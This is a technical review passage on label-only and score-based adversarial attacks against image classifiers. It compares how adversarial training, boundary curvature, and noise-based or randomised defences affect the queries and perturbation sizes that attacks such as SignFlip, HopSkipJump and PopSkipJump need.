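Djilani and colleagues also report a 79% success rate for Square, but they describe it in two incompatible ways. In a summary of their findings, they say Square's success rate drops from 79.04% to 16.06% when the target is adversarially trained. That would make 79.04% the rate on the standard network at a limit of 4/255, since 16.06% is almost exactly the rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at that limit. In describing their results, however, they say Square reaches 79% at a limit of 16/255 with twice as many queries. They use this figure to show that the gap between the two networks narrows, which suggests it is the rate on the adversarially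 trained network.

Djilani and colleagues also say that only one attack, which combines queries with surrogates, exceeds 30% success on adversarially trained networks even at very large limits. This suggests that the 79% was measured on the standard network, but the remark may not cover Square, and it doesn't show which limit the 79% belongs to. It is safer to compare the success rate of more than 40% on the standard ResNet-50 with the 16.05% on the adversarially trained one, a reduction of about three-fifths or more.

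Results from Shukla and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the missing success rate for SignFlip, a label-only attack, on the standard network. With the same number of queries, their attack succeeded on 20.1% of photographs at an L2 limit of 5 and 37.2% at a limit of 10. A change that shifts every value by 4/255 has an L2 length of 6.1, which lies between those limits. If SignFlip does about as well, its success rate on the standard network is somewhere between 20% and 30%, and adversarial training reduces it to 4.29%.

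However, adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, lists an accuracy of 76.52% for a standard ResNet-50 and 64.02% for the adversarially trained one that Djilani and colleagues attacked. If SignFlip changes 4.29% of the adversarially trained network's correct labels, its accuracy under attack is about 61%. The standard network would have about the same accuracy if the attack succeeded on 20% of the photographs the network had labelled correctly.

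The two networks could therefore make similar total numbers of mistakes against this attacker. In that case, adversarial training would mostly replace errors caused by the attack with errors on unaltered photographs. But with white-box access, AutoAttack reduces the standard network's accuracy to zero, while the adversarially trained one keeps 34.96%, so the extra mistakes on unaltered photographs are easily worth accepting.

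A stronger label-only attack or a larger perturbation limit would also favour adversarial training in the comparison. SignFlip dates from 2020, and the thirteen attacks do not include ADBA or DPAttack. At an L∞ limit of 0.05, about three times as large as 4/255, DPAttack fools a standard ResNet-50 almost every time within 1,000 queries. At a limit of 16/255, Djilani and colleagues report only that SignFlip and Square both have success rates above 20% against ordinary adversarial training.

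### Whether better white-box defences help

The networks that do best under AutoAttack generally also do best under SignFlip. From ResNet-18 to Swin-L, AutoAttack's success rate falls by 49%, Square's by 58% and SignFlip's by 64%. Refinements that researchers judge by white-box results therefore seem to help proportionally at least as much against an attacker who sees only labels. The improvement under SignFlip is small in percentage points because SignFlip already failed to change ResNet-18's label on more than 95% of the photographs.

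However, AutoAttack is not a good guide to small differences under SignFlip. Among the four most robust networks in the table, Swin-L has nearly the lowest attack success rate under AutoAttack but the highest under SignFlip. The difference between Swin-L and Swin-B under SignFlip is fewer than 20 photographs out of 5,000, so the order of these four could easily change with another set of photographs.

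Djilani and colleagues credit large-scale data augmentation for the improvement. But the four networks also have newer designs, more pretraining and more weights than the three above them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. Size alone seems to matter little among the best networks, since doubling the number of weights has no consistent effect on results under SignFlip.

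The researchers also suggest that Square struggles because heavy augmentation makes the target's decision boundary unlike the surrogate's, but Square doesn't use a surrogate. A simpler explanation is that the boundary is farther from the input, so a change of 4/255 must point in a much better direction to reach it.

### Robustness gain

A success rate depends on the perturbation limit that the experimenter chooses. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, instead compare how large a change each network requires. They define the robustness gain, η, as a ratio:

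η = L2 length needed to fool the adversarially trained network / L2 length needed to fool the standard network

A gain of 1 means adversarial training gives no protection, and a gain of 10 means the attacker needs a change ten times as large.

The white-box attack was DeepFool, which treats the network's scores as if they changed at a constant rate. It uses the gradients to predict where the decision boundary is, moves the picture there, and repeats until the label changes. On 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, it needed a change with an L2 length of 0.209 for a standard ResNet-50 and 3.618 for an adversarially trained one, a robustness gain of about 17. Averaged over the whole picture, the change per value is 0.14/255 for the standard network and 2.4/255 for the adversarially trained one, so both changes would be hard to see.

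Rahmati and colleagues then ran three label-only attacks, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, and GeoDA, on 300 photographs that both networks classify correctly. GeoDA is built on the assumption that the decision boundary is nearly flat. With the same query budget, the attacks needed larger changes to fool the adversarially trained network than the standard one. But the robustness gain was generally smaller than under white-box attack, and it grew as the attacker made more queries. The researchers conclude that adversarial training adds less robustness when the attacker has less information.

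### Why a flatter boundary helps an attacker

Rahmati and colleagues attribute the lower gain to the decision boundary, which earlier studies had found to be flatter in adversarially trained networks. Where the boundary curves, HopSkipJump's early estimates of the best direction are unreliable closer to the photograph. On a perfectly flat boundary, that direction is the same everywhere, so the attacker can reuse estimates from earlier rounds.

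GeoDA's results fit this explanation. On the standard network, GeoDA and HopSkipJump needed changes of almost the same length. On the adversarially trained network, GeoDA needed much smaller changes than HopSkipJump for the same number of queries, as one would expect if that network's boundary better matches what GeoDA assumes.

DeepFool also reached the boundary in fewer steps on the adversarially trained network, with a median of two instead of four and a maximum of four instead of fifteen. Its straight-line predictions were more accurate on that network, although the boundary was much farther away.

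The flat-boundary calculation for a single estimate shows how better directions reduce the robustness gain. The boundary distance is the shortest possible distance divided by the gradient cosine, so comparing the two networks at the same budget gives

η ≈ 17 × (cosine on the standard network / cosine on the adversarially trained network)

If the attacker's directions are equally good on both networks, the gain stays at 17 however few labels the attacker has. If the directions are twice as good on the adversarially trained network, the gain falls to about 8.5.

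Besides flatness, a lower gain could come from the limit on how much a picture can change. Liu and colleagues found that a random direction typically reaches a standard ResNet-50's boundary at an L2 distance of about 47. A gain of 17 would put the adversarially trained network's boundary about 800 away in a random direction, but two pictures of this size can be at most 388 apart, the distance between an entirely black picture and an entirely white one.

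The actual ceiling is even lower. An image of pure random noise is typically at a distance of about 150 from a photograph. An attacker who blends the photograph with noise until the label changes, as HopSkipJump does, starts no farther away than that. The gain at the start of the search is therefore at most about 3, whatever the shape of the boundary, and it can rise towards 17 only as the attacker gets closer to each network's nearest boundary point. Rahmati and colleagues do not separate this effect from that of flatness, so their results do not show how much of the reduction comes from better direction estimates.

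### What a more distant boundary costs in labels

A lower robustness gain doesn't mean that the attacker can succeed with a similar number of labels on both networks. Suppose that both boundaries are flat, that the nearest boundary points are at the distances DeepFool found, and that the attacker may make a change with an L2 length of 6.1. (This is the length of a change that shifts every value by 4/255.) The gradient cosine must then be at least the boundary distance divided by 6.1. The formula for the cosine of an estimate gives the number of labels:

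| Network | Distance to the nearest boundary point | Cosine the attacker needs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.209 | 0.034 | about 280 |
| Adversarially trained | 3.618 | 0.59 | about 130,000 |

The boundary of the adversarially trained network is 17 times as far away, but reaching it takes about 460 times as many labels. The cosine grows only with the square root of the number of labels, so raising it 17-fold takes at least 17², or about 300, times as many. The actual factor is larger because each additional label raises the cosine less as it approaches 1.

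These numbers are for a typical photograph and an attacker who searches all 150,528 dimensions. The curved boundary of a real standard network would raise the 280, as HopSkipJump's results at 1,000 queries show, and using smooth patterns could lower both numbers. Even so, the calculation explains SignFlip's results. A thousand labels are enough to fool a standard network on a fair share of photographs, but they fool an adversarially trained one only on photographs unusually close to the boundary.

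### Measuring the curvature

Sun measured the curvature of the decision boundary directly, using only labels. The method adds a step to CGBA, an attack that resembles HopSkipJump but searches along a semicircle.

1. **Choose a slice.** The program takes a two-dimensional slice through image space that contains the original photograph, a known boundary point and the estimated gradient direction.
2. **Find another boundary point.** It searches along a semicircle within the slice until the label changes.
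3. **Draw possible boundaries.** Many circles pass through both boundary points, from nearly straight to sharply curved. Each has one point closest to the photograph, and together these closest points form a curve.
4. **Pick the best circle.** The program searches along this curve for the place where the label changes, which identifies the circle that best matches the boundary.

The curvature is 1 divided by the circle's radius. Sun measures the radius in units of the distance from the photograph to the known boundary point. A curvature of 25 means the boundary bends like a circle with a radius one twenty-fifth of that distance, and a curvature near 0 means the boundary is almost straight.

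The table gives Sun's results for four ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The percentage above each column is the network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The 35% network is the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from RobustBlack. Sun reports the logarithms of the curvatures, and the table gives the curvatures themselves, assuming the logarithms are natural.

| L2 distance from the photograph | Standard, 0% | Adversarially trained, 26% | Adversarially trained, 29% | Adversarially trained, 35% |
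|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 | 25.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 40–50 | 28.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 50–60 | 29.7 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 60–70 | 30.6 | 6.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| 70–80 | 31.2 | 8.5 | 10.6 | 8.2 |

All three adversarially trained networks have much flatter boundaries than the standard one, and the difference is largest close to the photograph. The standard network's curvature is about 21 times that of the most robust network at distances of 30 to 40, and about four times at 70 to 80. This pattern is plausible because adversarial training uses small changes and may affect the boundary less at a distance.

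Sun found the same general result on CIFAR-10, where all seven adversarially trained networks had lower curvature than the standard one. Three ImageNet networks made robust to ordinary image corruption were only slightly flatter than the standard network, with curvatures of 15 to 18 at the shortest distances. Lower curvature therefore seems to come with adversarial robustness more than with robustness in general.

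Sun also argues that curvature follows the exact degree of robustness, but the evidence for this is weaker. In four of the five distance ranges, the 29% network has a more curved boundary than the less robust 26% network. The estimates also depend on how well the attack works. When Sun used 40 queries instead of 10 for the first direction estimate on a standard CIFAR-10 network, the typical curvature estimate fell from about 6.0 to 4.4.

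### How far flatness explains the lower gain

Sun's table is for attacks that need a particular wrong label. Rahmati and colleagues accepted any wrong label, and Sun found much lower curvature under that condition on the standard ImageNet network. At distances of 30 to 40, the curvature was 25.5 for a chosen label and 0.4 for any wrong label. At distances below 10, it was 9.3 and 0.5, respectively.

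Adversarial training therefore has much less curvature to remove when any wrong label will do. Sun did not measure this kind of boundary on adversarially trained networks, but GeoDA's results suggest that adversarial training does flatten it further. Flatness probably helps the attacker more, though, when the attack must produce a particular label, such as "gibbon". The distances in Sun's table matter for that kind of attack, because HopSkipJump's median distance for a chosen label is still about 72 after 1,000 queries.

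A flat boundary also doesn't make an attack quick, and Sun warns against reading curvature as a measure of an attack's speed or success. Sun measured the robust ImageNet networks for 60 rounds and the standard one for 40, because the attack converged at different speeds. On a standard ResNet-50, a new attack that uses the curvature estimates did only slightly better than the version of CGBA designed for chosen labels. After 1,000 queries, its average L2 distance for a chosen label was 62.8, compared with 63.9 for CGBA.

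### How the advantage changes with the query budget

Adversarial training still protects a network when the attacker sees only labels. At the same query budget, the attacks need larger input changes to fool the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and SignFlip's low success rates also suggest that the protection holds. The advantage over standard training may grow or shrink as the attacker loses information, depending on how it is measured.

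| Measure | White-box attack | Label-only attack | Change in the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness gain in L2 | about 17 | generally lower, and lower still with fewer queries | Shrinks |
| Difference in success rate at 4/255 | 56 percentage points | 36 points at most | Shrinks |
| Ratio of success rates at 4/255 | 2.3 | perhaps 5 or 6, and 9 at most | Probably grows |

White-box attacks succeed 100% of the time against the standard ResNet-50 and 43.84% of the time against the adversarially trained one. With 1,000 label-only queries, the success rate against the standard network is at most 40% and probably in the twenties, while SignFlip succeeds 4.29% of the time against the adversarially trained network. Rahmati and colleagues measured the robustness gain at several query budgets.

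The difference in percentage points shrinks because the attack fails more often on both networks. The ratio probably grows because, with 1,000 labels, the attack can reach many of the standard network's nearby boundaries but few of the adversarially trained network's more distant ones. This comparison covers only white-box access and one label-only budget, so it does not show how the ratio changes at other budgets, such as 100 labels.

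The difference in percentage points is the most useful of the three measures for someone who wants to know how many photographs an attacker can get misclassified. This difference must approach zero as the attacker's budget approaches zero. An attacker with only a few labels and a limit of 4/255 would probably fail on most photographs with either network. The two networks would then look about equally robust, even though one has a decision boundary 17 times as far from the typical photograph as the other.

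## When the answers are noisy

HopSkipJump and similar attacks assume that the same picture always gets the same label. People are not that consistent, and a network's owner can add random noise to make its answers inconsistent too. Even a few wrong answers can make a label-only attack fail. An attack designed for noisy answers can still succeed, but it needs more queries, sometimes far more.

### How one wrong answer ruins a binary search

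Suppose the attacker wants to find the decision boundary on the line between the panda photograph, at position 0, and an image that the viewer calls a gibbon, at position 1, and that the boundary is at 0.30. The attacker asks about the midpoint, 0.50, and the viewer says "gibbon", so the boundary must be below 0.50. The viewer then says "panda" at 0.25 and "gibbon" at 0.375, and the search narrows toward 0.30.

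Now suppose the viewer wrongly answers "panda" to the first question, at 0.50. The attacker discards the lower half of the line, which contains the boundary. The viewer then correctly answers "gibbon" for every later picture, all of which are above 0.50, so the search converges on 0.50. These correct answers can't fix the mistake, because the attacker never returns to the discarded half.

If the viewer slips in the other direction and says "gibbon" at 0.25, the search ends there, well inside the panda region. HopSkipJump then tries to estimate the gradient by adding tiny random changes to the image, but none of them crosses the boundary. The viewer says "panda" every time except for random slips, which contain no information about the gradient.

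Early errors matter most, because by the fifth question a mistake can shift the result by at most 1/32 of the line. If 5% of answers are wrong at random, the chance of at least one error in the first five questions is 23%. If 10% are wrong, it is 41%. HopSkipJump runs a new search in every round, so several searches will probably go wrong in a thirty-round attack.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, measured the effect on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. They replaced a fixed share of a network's answers with another digit chosen at random and attacked 500 pictures. The table gives the median L2 boundary distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

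| Wrong answers | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

An appendix lists the same distances as a hundred times larger, so the ratios are more reliable than the absolute sizes. With 10% of answers wrong, HopSkipJump's changes are six times as large as without noise. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer helps, but it triples the number of questions needed for each decision, and the distance is still about twice PopSkipJump's.

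The Boundary Attack does even worse. With 5% of answers wrong, its median distance rises more than thirtyfold, whether or not the attacker repeats each query three times and takes the majority answer. Majority voting reduces the error rate to about 0.7%, but the attack makes about 27,000 decisions, so about 200 are still wrong. A single wrong answer of "gibbon" can make the program accept a position on the panda side of the boundary.

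### A model of noisy answers

PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJump for classifiers whose answers are partly random. It assumes the same S-shaped curve as the earlier formula for a viewer, here along the line of the search:

p = λ + (1 − 2λ) σ(s(x − z)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4u))

Here p is the probability of "gibbon", x is the position of the picture and z is the position of the boundary. As before, λ is the flip rate and s is the boundary slope. The 4 in the exponent makes s equal to the slope of the curve at the boundary when λ is zero. The earlier formula has no 4, so its s is four times as large for the same curve.

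Psychologists use curves of this kind, called psychometric functions, to describe how an observer's answers change with a stimulus. A psychometric function includes a lapse rate for slips unrelated to what the observer sees. If slips are equally likely in both directions, the function has the same form as PopSkipJump's model, with λ as the lapse rate. The mathematics of the attack therefore applies to a person as well as to a network, provided the person's boundary doesn't move.

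Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say the model could describe noisy human answers, among other cases, but they tested it only on networks. The networks' output probabilities had the expected shape for almost all the images they checked. The curve was closer to a sharp step on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

### PopSkipJump's search

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a procedure that never rules out any part of the line completely.

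1. **List the possibilities.** The program lays out a grid of possible boundary positions, slopes and flip rates, and gives every combination the same weight. For CIFAR-10 the grid has 301 positions, 31 slopes and two flip rates.
2. **Choose the most informative question.** For each point on the line, the program calculates how much an answer there would be expected to reduce its uncertainty about the three unknowns. It queries the point with the highest value.
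3. **Update the weights.** The program multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of the answer under that combination. This is Bayes' rule.
4. **Decide whether to stop.** About every ten queries, the program calculates how many labels the next gradient estimate will need. It stops searching when ten more search queries change that number by ten or less.

The third step protects the search from occasional false answers. Suppose the boundary is sharp and λ is 10%. Each answer multiplies the weight of the positions that agree with it by 0.9 and the weight of the others by 0.1. A false answer therefore cuts the true position's weight by a factor of nine relative to the positions that agree with that answer, but a correct answer that distinguishes the same positions restores the balance. An ordinary binary search in effect multiplies the true position's weight by zero after a false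 answer, so later correct answers can't restore it.

The stopping rule balances the queries used in the search against those needed afterwards to estimate the gradient. If the search stops too soon, the image may lie some distance from the boundary, and random changes to it will mostly get the same answer. The sampling radius r is the distance that a random change typically moves the image along the gradient. For a sharp boundary, missing by r multiplies the labels needed for a gradient estimate by about 2.7, and missing by 2r multiplies them by about 55. A few more search queries add little to the total, because gradient estimation typically takes at least a hundred times as many queries as the search.

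### How many labels the gradient estimate needs

The formula for the gradient cosine without noise contained a constant α, about 0.80, for the average amount that one label adds along the gradient. Noise makes α smaller. Solving the formula for the number of labels gives

n ≈ (C² / (1 − C²)) × (d − 1) / α²

where C is the cosine the attacker wants and d is the number of dimensions. In each round, PopSkipJump calculates the cosine that HopSkipJump would reach without noise, then uses the estimated slope and flip rate to find how many noisy labels give the same cosine. The cost rises with 1/α², so halving α quadruples it.

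Randomly flipping a fraction λ of the answers multiplies α by 1 − 2λ, because each wrong answer cancels a right one. At λ = 10%, 100 answers include 90 right and 10 wrong, which leaves a net 80 right answers. To compensate, the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2λ)² times as many labels, which is 1.23 times as many at λ = 5% and 1.56 times as many at 10%.

In the MNIST test, PopSkipJump's median number of queries rose from 14,270 without noise to 17,856 at 5% and 17,931 at 10%, an increase of about a quarter in both cases. The increase at 10% is smaller than the formula predicts because the flips were not symmetric. When a picture already has a wrong label, a flip to a random digit restores the original label only one time in nine. Allowing for this gives a multiplier of 1.27 at 10%, very close to the measured one. At 5% it gives 1.12, which is below the measured increase, possibly because the program's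 grid had only two flip rates and it used more queries than necessary. A viewer who chooses between "panda" and "gibbon" has only one possible wrong answer, so the formula's multiplier of 1.56 applies.

Majority voting is a poor way to use these labels. With λ at 10%, 1,000 labels on 1,000 different random changes are worth 640 noiseless ones. If the attacker asks about 333 changes three times each, the majority answers are wrong only 2.8% of the time, but they are worth about 300 noiseless labels. Averaging over different changes already cancels random flips, so repeating questions gains little.

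### Why a blurred boundary costs more

A blurred boundary can force the attacker to ask many more questions, because most of them fall where the answers are least certain. The number needed depends on the boundary slope multiplied by the sampling radius, s × r, which is roughly how much a typical random change alters the probability of "gibbon". If s × r is 0.1, the change raises the probability from 50% to about 60%, or lowers it to about 40%, so each answer is mostly chance.

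For an image exactly on the boundary, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replace the S-shaped curve with a straight slope and get these values:

| s × r | α, with no random flips | Labels needed, compared with a sharp boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.4 times |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 16 times |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 64 times |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1,600 times |

When s × r is small, α is about 2 × s × r. When s × r is 0.1, the blur increases the number of labels an attacker needs by as much as a flip rate of 37% would. Flips and blur each multiply that number, so if a viewer has that much blur and a flip rate of 10%, the attacker needs about 25 times as many labels as with noiseless answers, or about 1,000 instead of 40.

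The attacker can reduce the effect of noise by making larger random changes to the picture. On a picture with 784 pixels, each of HopSkipJump's changes is only 1/784 as long as the distance between the current altered picture and the original. PopSkipJump's changes are about 200 times as long on MNIST. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump works about as well with much longer changes when there is no noise, so the attacker loses little by using them.

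The longer changes seem to account for much of PopSkipJump's advantage. In tests with a blurred boundary, HopSkipJump with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to reach the same distance. Giving it PopSkipJump's sampling radius improved it greatly, although PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries. The exact formula for the number of labels matters less. Multiplying HopSkipJump's labels per round by up to five hardly changed its performance for a given total number of queries.

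The size of a full photograph limits this remedy. Only about 1/388 of the length of a random change to its 150,528 values lies along the gradient. An image of pure noise is an L2 distance of about 150 from a photograph, so r can't be much more than 0.4. If a viewer's answers go from reliably "panda" to reliably "gibbon" over a distance of 4 or more, s × r is at most about 0.1. A transition that wide is plausible for a person, since people can barely see changes of that length. Searching only smooth patterns would raise the limit, because each random change would spread over far fewer dimensions.

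### Noise as a defence

Several groups have proposed deliberately adding noise to a network's answers. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, add a little random noise to every picture before the network classifies it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 2.5 steps on the 255-step scale, lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.1% to 75.5%. The table gives HopSkipJump's success rates on 250 photographs at an L2 limit of 5.

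| Queries | No noise | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 64.0% | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 88.4% | 20.4% | 7.6% |
| 20,000 | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |

In the same test, the attack succeeded 36.0% of the time against an adversarially trained network at 20,000 queries. Much of that 36.0% probably consists of pictures the network mislabels anyway, since it was right on only 57.9% of unaltered photographs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that one line of code protects better than adversarial training.

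The noise works mainly as blur. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 changed the label of about 2% of unaltered pictures, but it changed about 19% of the answers to HopSkipJump's queries, which lie near the boundary. For a flat boundary, its cost to the attacker has a simple form:

labels needed, compared with no noise = 1 + (noise / r)²

If the attacker's random changes move the image along the gradient as far as the noise typically does, the noise only doubles the number of queries the attacker needs. If they move it a hundredth as far, the number rises about 10,000 times. With HopSkipJump's published settings, when the image is at a distance of 5 from an ImageNet photograph, the changes move it less than 1/100,000 as far along the gradient as noise of 0.01 does. Some versions of the program may use larger changes, but the defence clearly benefits from a setting the attacker is free to alter.

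Byun and colleagues tested whether majority voting could defeat their defence. With 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded on 89.2% of images without noise and 22.7% with noise of 0.01. With 200,000 queries and the same noise, it succeeded on 31.0%, or 46.6% if the attacker sent each query twenty times and took the majority answer. With only 10,000 queries, voting lowered the success rate because the attacker could make too few different queries.

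The researchers also found that noise changed more of the answers as the attacker repeated each question more, from 19% without repetition to 41% with twenty repetitions. They take this as evidence that the defence is hard to evade. It could equally mean that the attack was working better, since an accurate search stays close to the boundary, where noise changes up to half of the answers.

### Noise inside the network and randomised cleaning

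A defender can also add noise to a network's internal signals. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) compared this with input noise on CIFAR-10. Under SignFlip, an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 20.5% without a defence, 82.5% with internal noise and 85.5% with input noise. The defences reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures by about four to six percentage points. The researchers note that RayS, another label-only attack, remained more effective than the score-based attacks even against the defended networks.

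With 1,000 queries and no averaging, the Square attack, which uses scores, reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with internal noise to 54.5%. Averaging ten answers per image reduced it further, to 37.3% with the same number of queries and to 21.1% with 10,000. Averaging might also weaken the protection against SignFlip, which uses only labels, but averaging was tested only with attacks that use scores.

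The defence in *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides a picture into patches and sends each patch through a small network trained to remove adversarial patterns. It picks each patch's network at random from several, so an attacker can't predict which one it will use. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for unaltered pictures and after 2,500 queries from two label-only attacks.

| Defence | Unaltered | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
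|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| Random input noise | 77.1% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| One fixed cleaning network | 86.3% | 66.0% | 81.7% |
| Randomised cleaning | 84.1% | 82.9% | 84.8% |

Under the Boundary Attack, randomised cleaning protects much better than a single fixed network, so the random choice seems to matter more than the cleaning. HopSkipJump's results are harder to interpret because it did little more damage with 2,500 queries than with 200, even to the undefended network. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the defences compare against an attack that works. The noise in this test also lowered accuracy by almost 18 points before any attack, which cancels nearly all of its benefit under HopSkipJump.

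### Noise in the scores

Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, add noise to the network's scores instead of its input. They derive how the number of queries an attacker needs depends on the amount of noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies that number by about 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 9 million on MNIST, with almost no loss of accuracy.

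These figures are so large because the derivation is for an attacker who compares scores. On Inception-v3, an unlikely label's score typically differs by about 0.00000005 between two nearby queries, so noise of 0.01 hides the difference. Aithal and Li also consider an attacker who repeats the same query and averages the scores, but conclude that this would take an impractical number of repetitions.

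Their formula depends heavily on the attacker's step size. They argue that larger steps would make the gradient estimate less accurate, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump could use much larger steps with no visible loss of performance. The attacks differ, so this finding doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the most extreme figures doubtful as a measure of what an adaptable attacker would need.

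Aithal and Li say that score noise also stops label-only attacks within realistic query budgets. Small noise changes the label only when the top two scores are nearly equal, so it can stop these attacks only near the decision boundary. An attack that makes tiny random changes stays in that narrow zone, but one that makes larger changes can step outside it. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a defence that adjusts the scores to mislead attackers but leaves the label unchanged. Under SignFlip, the ResNet-50 was 20.4% accurate with this defence and 20.5% accurate without it.

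Recently proposed defences, such as those in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), also concentrate on attackers who see scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number, for example, doesn't change which score is highest, so an attacker who sees only the label would notice no difference.

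### Why the studies disagree

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against randomised defences, including input noise, random cropping and dropout (which switches off parts of the network at random). They concluded that the defences offer "almost no extra robustness" against label-only attacks. This seems to contradict Byun and colleagues, who found that input noise stops nearly all such attacks on ImageNet.

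Byun and colleagues fixed the number of queries and counted how many attacks succeeded, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, usually 32, and let PopSkipJump make as many queries as it needed in each round. They report that it may need a million queries at high noise levels, about 70 times the median for MNIST without noise. The blur formula gives a multiplier of that size when s × r is about 0.05.

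PopSkipJump also measured a different quantity, the distance from the original image to the boundary where the original label and the wrong one are equally likely. An attacker could locate this boundary by repeating the same queries endlessly. Noise can make the boundary harder to find without moving it. PopSkipJump found changes about as small as those from white-box attacks on the same noisy networks, so the boundary was still close to the original image.

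White-box attackers can average out noise too. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) found that three randomised defences failed against attackers who knew the network and the defence. More randomness forced those attackers to use more steps or larger changes but did not stop them.

Both conclusions can be right, because noise adds little protection against an attacker with a million queries but a great deal against one with 10,000 queries and an attack that ignores noise. Neither group tested PopSkipJump on ImageNet with a small fixed budget, so it is unclear how much protection would remain against a better attack with 10,000 queries.

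Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that their method, PopSkipJump, could help attack targets whose answers are naturally noisy, including people, but warn that success will depend greatly on the noise level. The attack as they ran it needs too many queries for a viewer who can answer 1,000 questions. Even without noise, the median attack used 14 times that many, on pictures with fewer than 800 pixels. A person could have a decision boundary close to the panda photograph and still appear robust, because the attacker would run out of questions before finding that boundary.

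## When the target changes between queries

PopSkipJump tolerates wrong answers as long as the probability of each answer to a given picture stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mention changing classifiers as one possible source of noise, but they model repeated queries as independent draws from a single, unchanging distribution. This covers a target whose answers vary at random between queries, but not one whose answer probabilities drift over time.

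The two kinds of change look alike over a few queries, since both can change the label for the same picture from "panda" to "gibbon". In resampling, each query goes to a random member of a fixed set of classifiers, so repeating it reveals how the set answers on average, but in drift, the target's decision boundary moves steadily and old answers become outdated.

A person probably shows both resampling and drift. Attention wanders and returns, which is close to resampling, while practice and fatigue build up over a session and cause drift. An attacker who asks 1,000 strangers one question each avoids most of the drift, but is then attacking the average viewer rather than a particular person.

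### Resampling behaves like noise

Suppose the owner keeps five networks and picks one at random to answer each query. On the line from the panda photograph, at position 0, to a gibbon image, at position 1, their boundaries are at 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. A picture at 0.32 lies beyond three of the five boundaries, so it gets "gibbon" 60% of the time. To the attacker, this looks like one network with a blurred boundary centred on 0.30. An attacker who repeats queries enough times will locate 0.30. This is the boundary of the average classifier, which gives each picture the label that most of the five networks give it.

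The attacker needs more labels when the target changes between queries. Suppose the random changes used to estimate the gradient are much smaller than the gaps between the boundaries. At 0.30, two networks always return "gibbon" and two always return "panda", so only the middle network's label varies with the changes. The average signal per label, α, falls to a fifth of its usual value, and the attacker needs 25 times as many labels. 1,000 labels are then only as informative as 40 from a single network, but 25,000 would be as informative as 1,000 from a single network.

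The dropout defence that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked is a target of this kind because, as they note, it can be understood as sampling from an ensemble of networks. Nguyen and colleagues also use resampling, since they draw fresh internal noise from the same distribution for each query.

### A ceiling under drift

Drift can shift the decision boundary or turn it. If the boundary only moves nearer to the photograph or farther away, its orientation stays the same, so old gradient estimates remain useful and the attacker only has to find the boundary again from time to time. If the boundary turns, the old estimates go out of date.

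A simple calculation shows how much a turning boundary limits the attacker. Suppose the gradient of k queries ago has a cosine of ρᵏ with the present one, where ρ is slightly less than 1. An answer from that time adds only ρᵏ times as much signal along the present gradient as a fresh answer does, but it adds just as much irrelevant pattern. The attacker should therefore give older answers less weight. The best weight for each answer turns out to be ρᵏ, and the whole history is then worth

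effective number of queries = 1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.999, the limit is about 500, however many queries the attacker makes. For a limit of 500, the earlier formula gives a maximum gradient cosine of about 0.046 with an ImageNet input and a sharp, noiseless boundary. The table shows how the limit depends on drift speed. Its last column assumes a flat boundary.

| ρ | Queries until an old gradient's cosine with the present one falls to 0.5 | Effective queries, at most | Gradient cosine, at most | Boundary distance, compared with the shortest possible |
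|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 | 0.015 | 69 times |
| 0.999 | 693 | 500 | 0.046 | 22 times |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 5,000 | 0.14 | 7 times |

An attacker who ignores the drift can do worse by asking more questions. At ρ = 0.999, an equally weighted average of the last 1,000 answers is as useful as about 400 fresh answers, but one of the last 10,000 is only as useful as 100.

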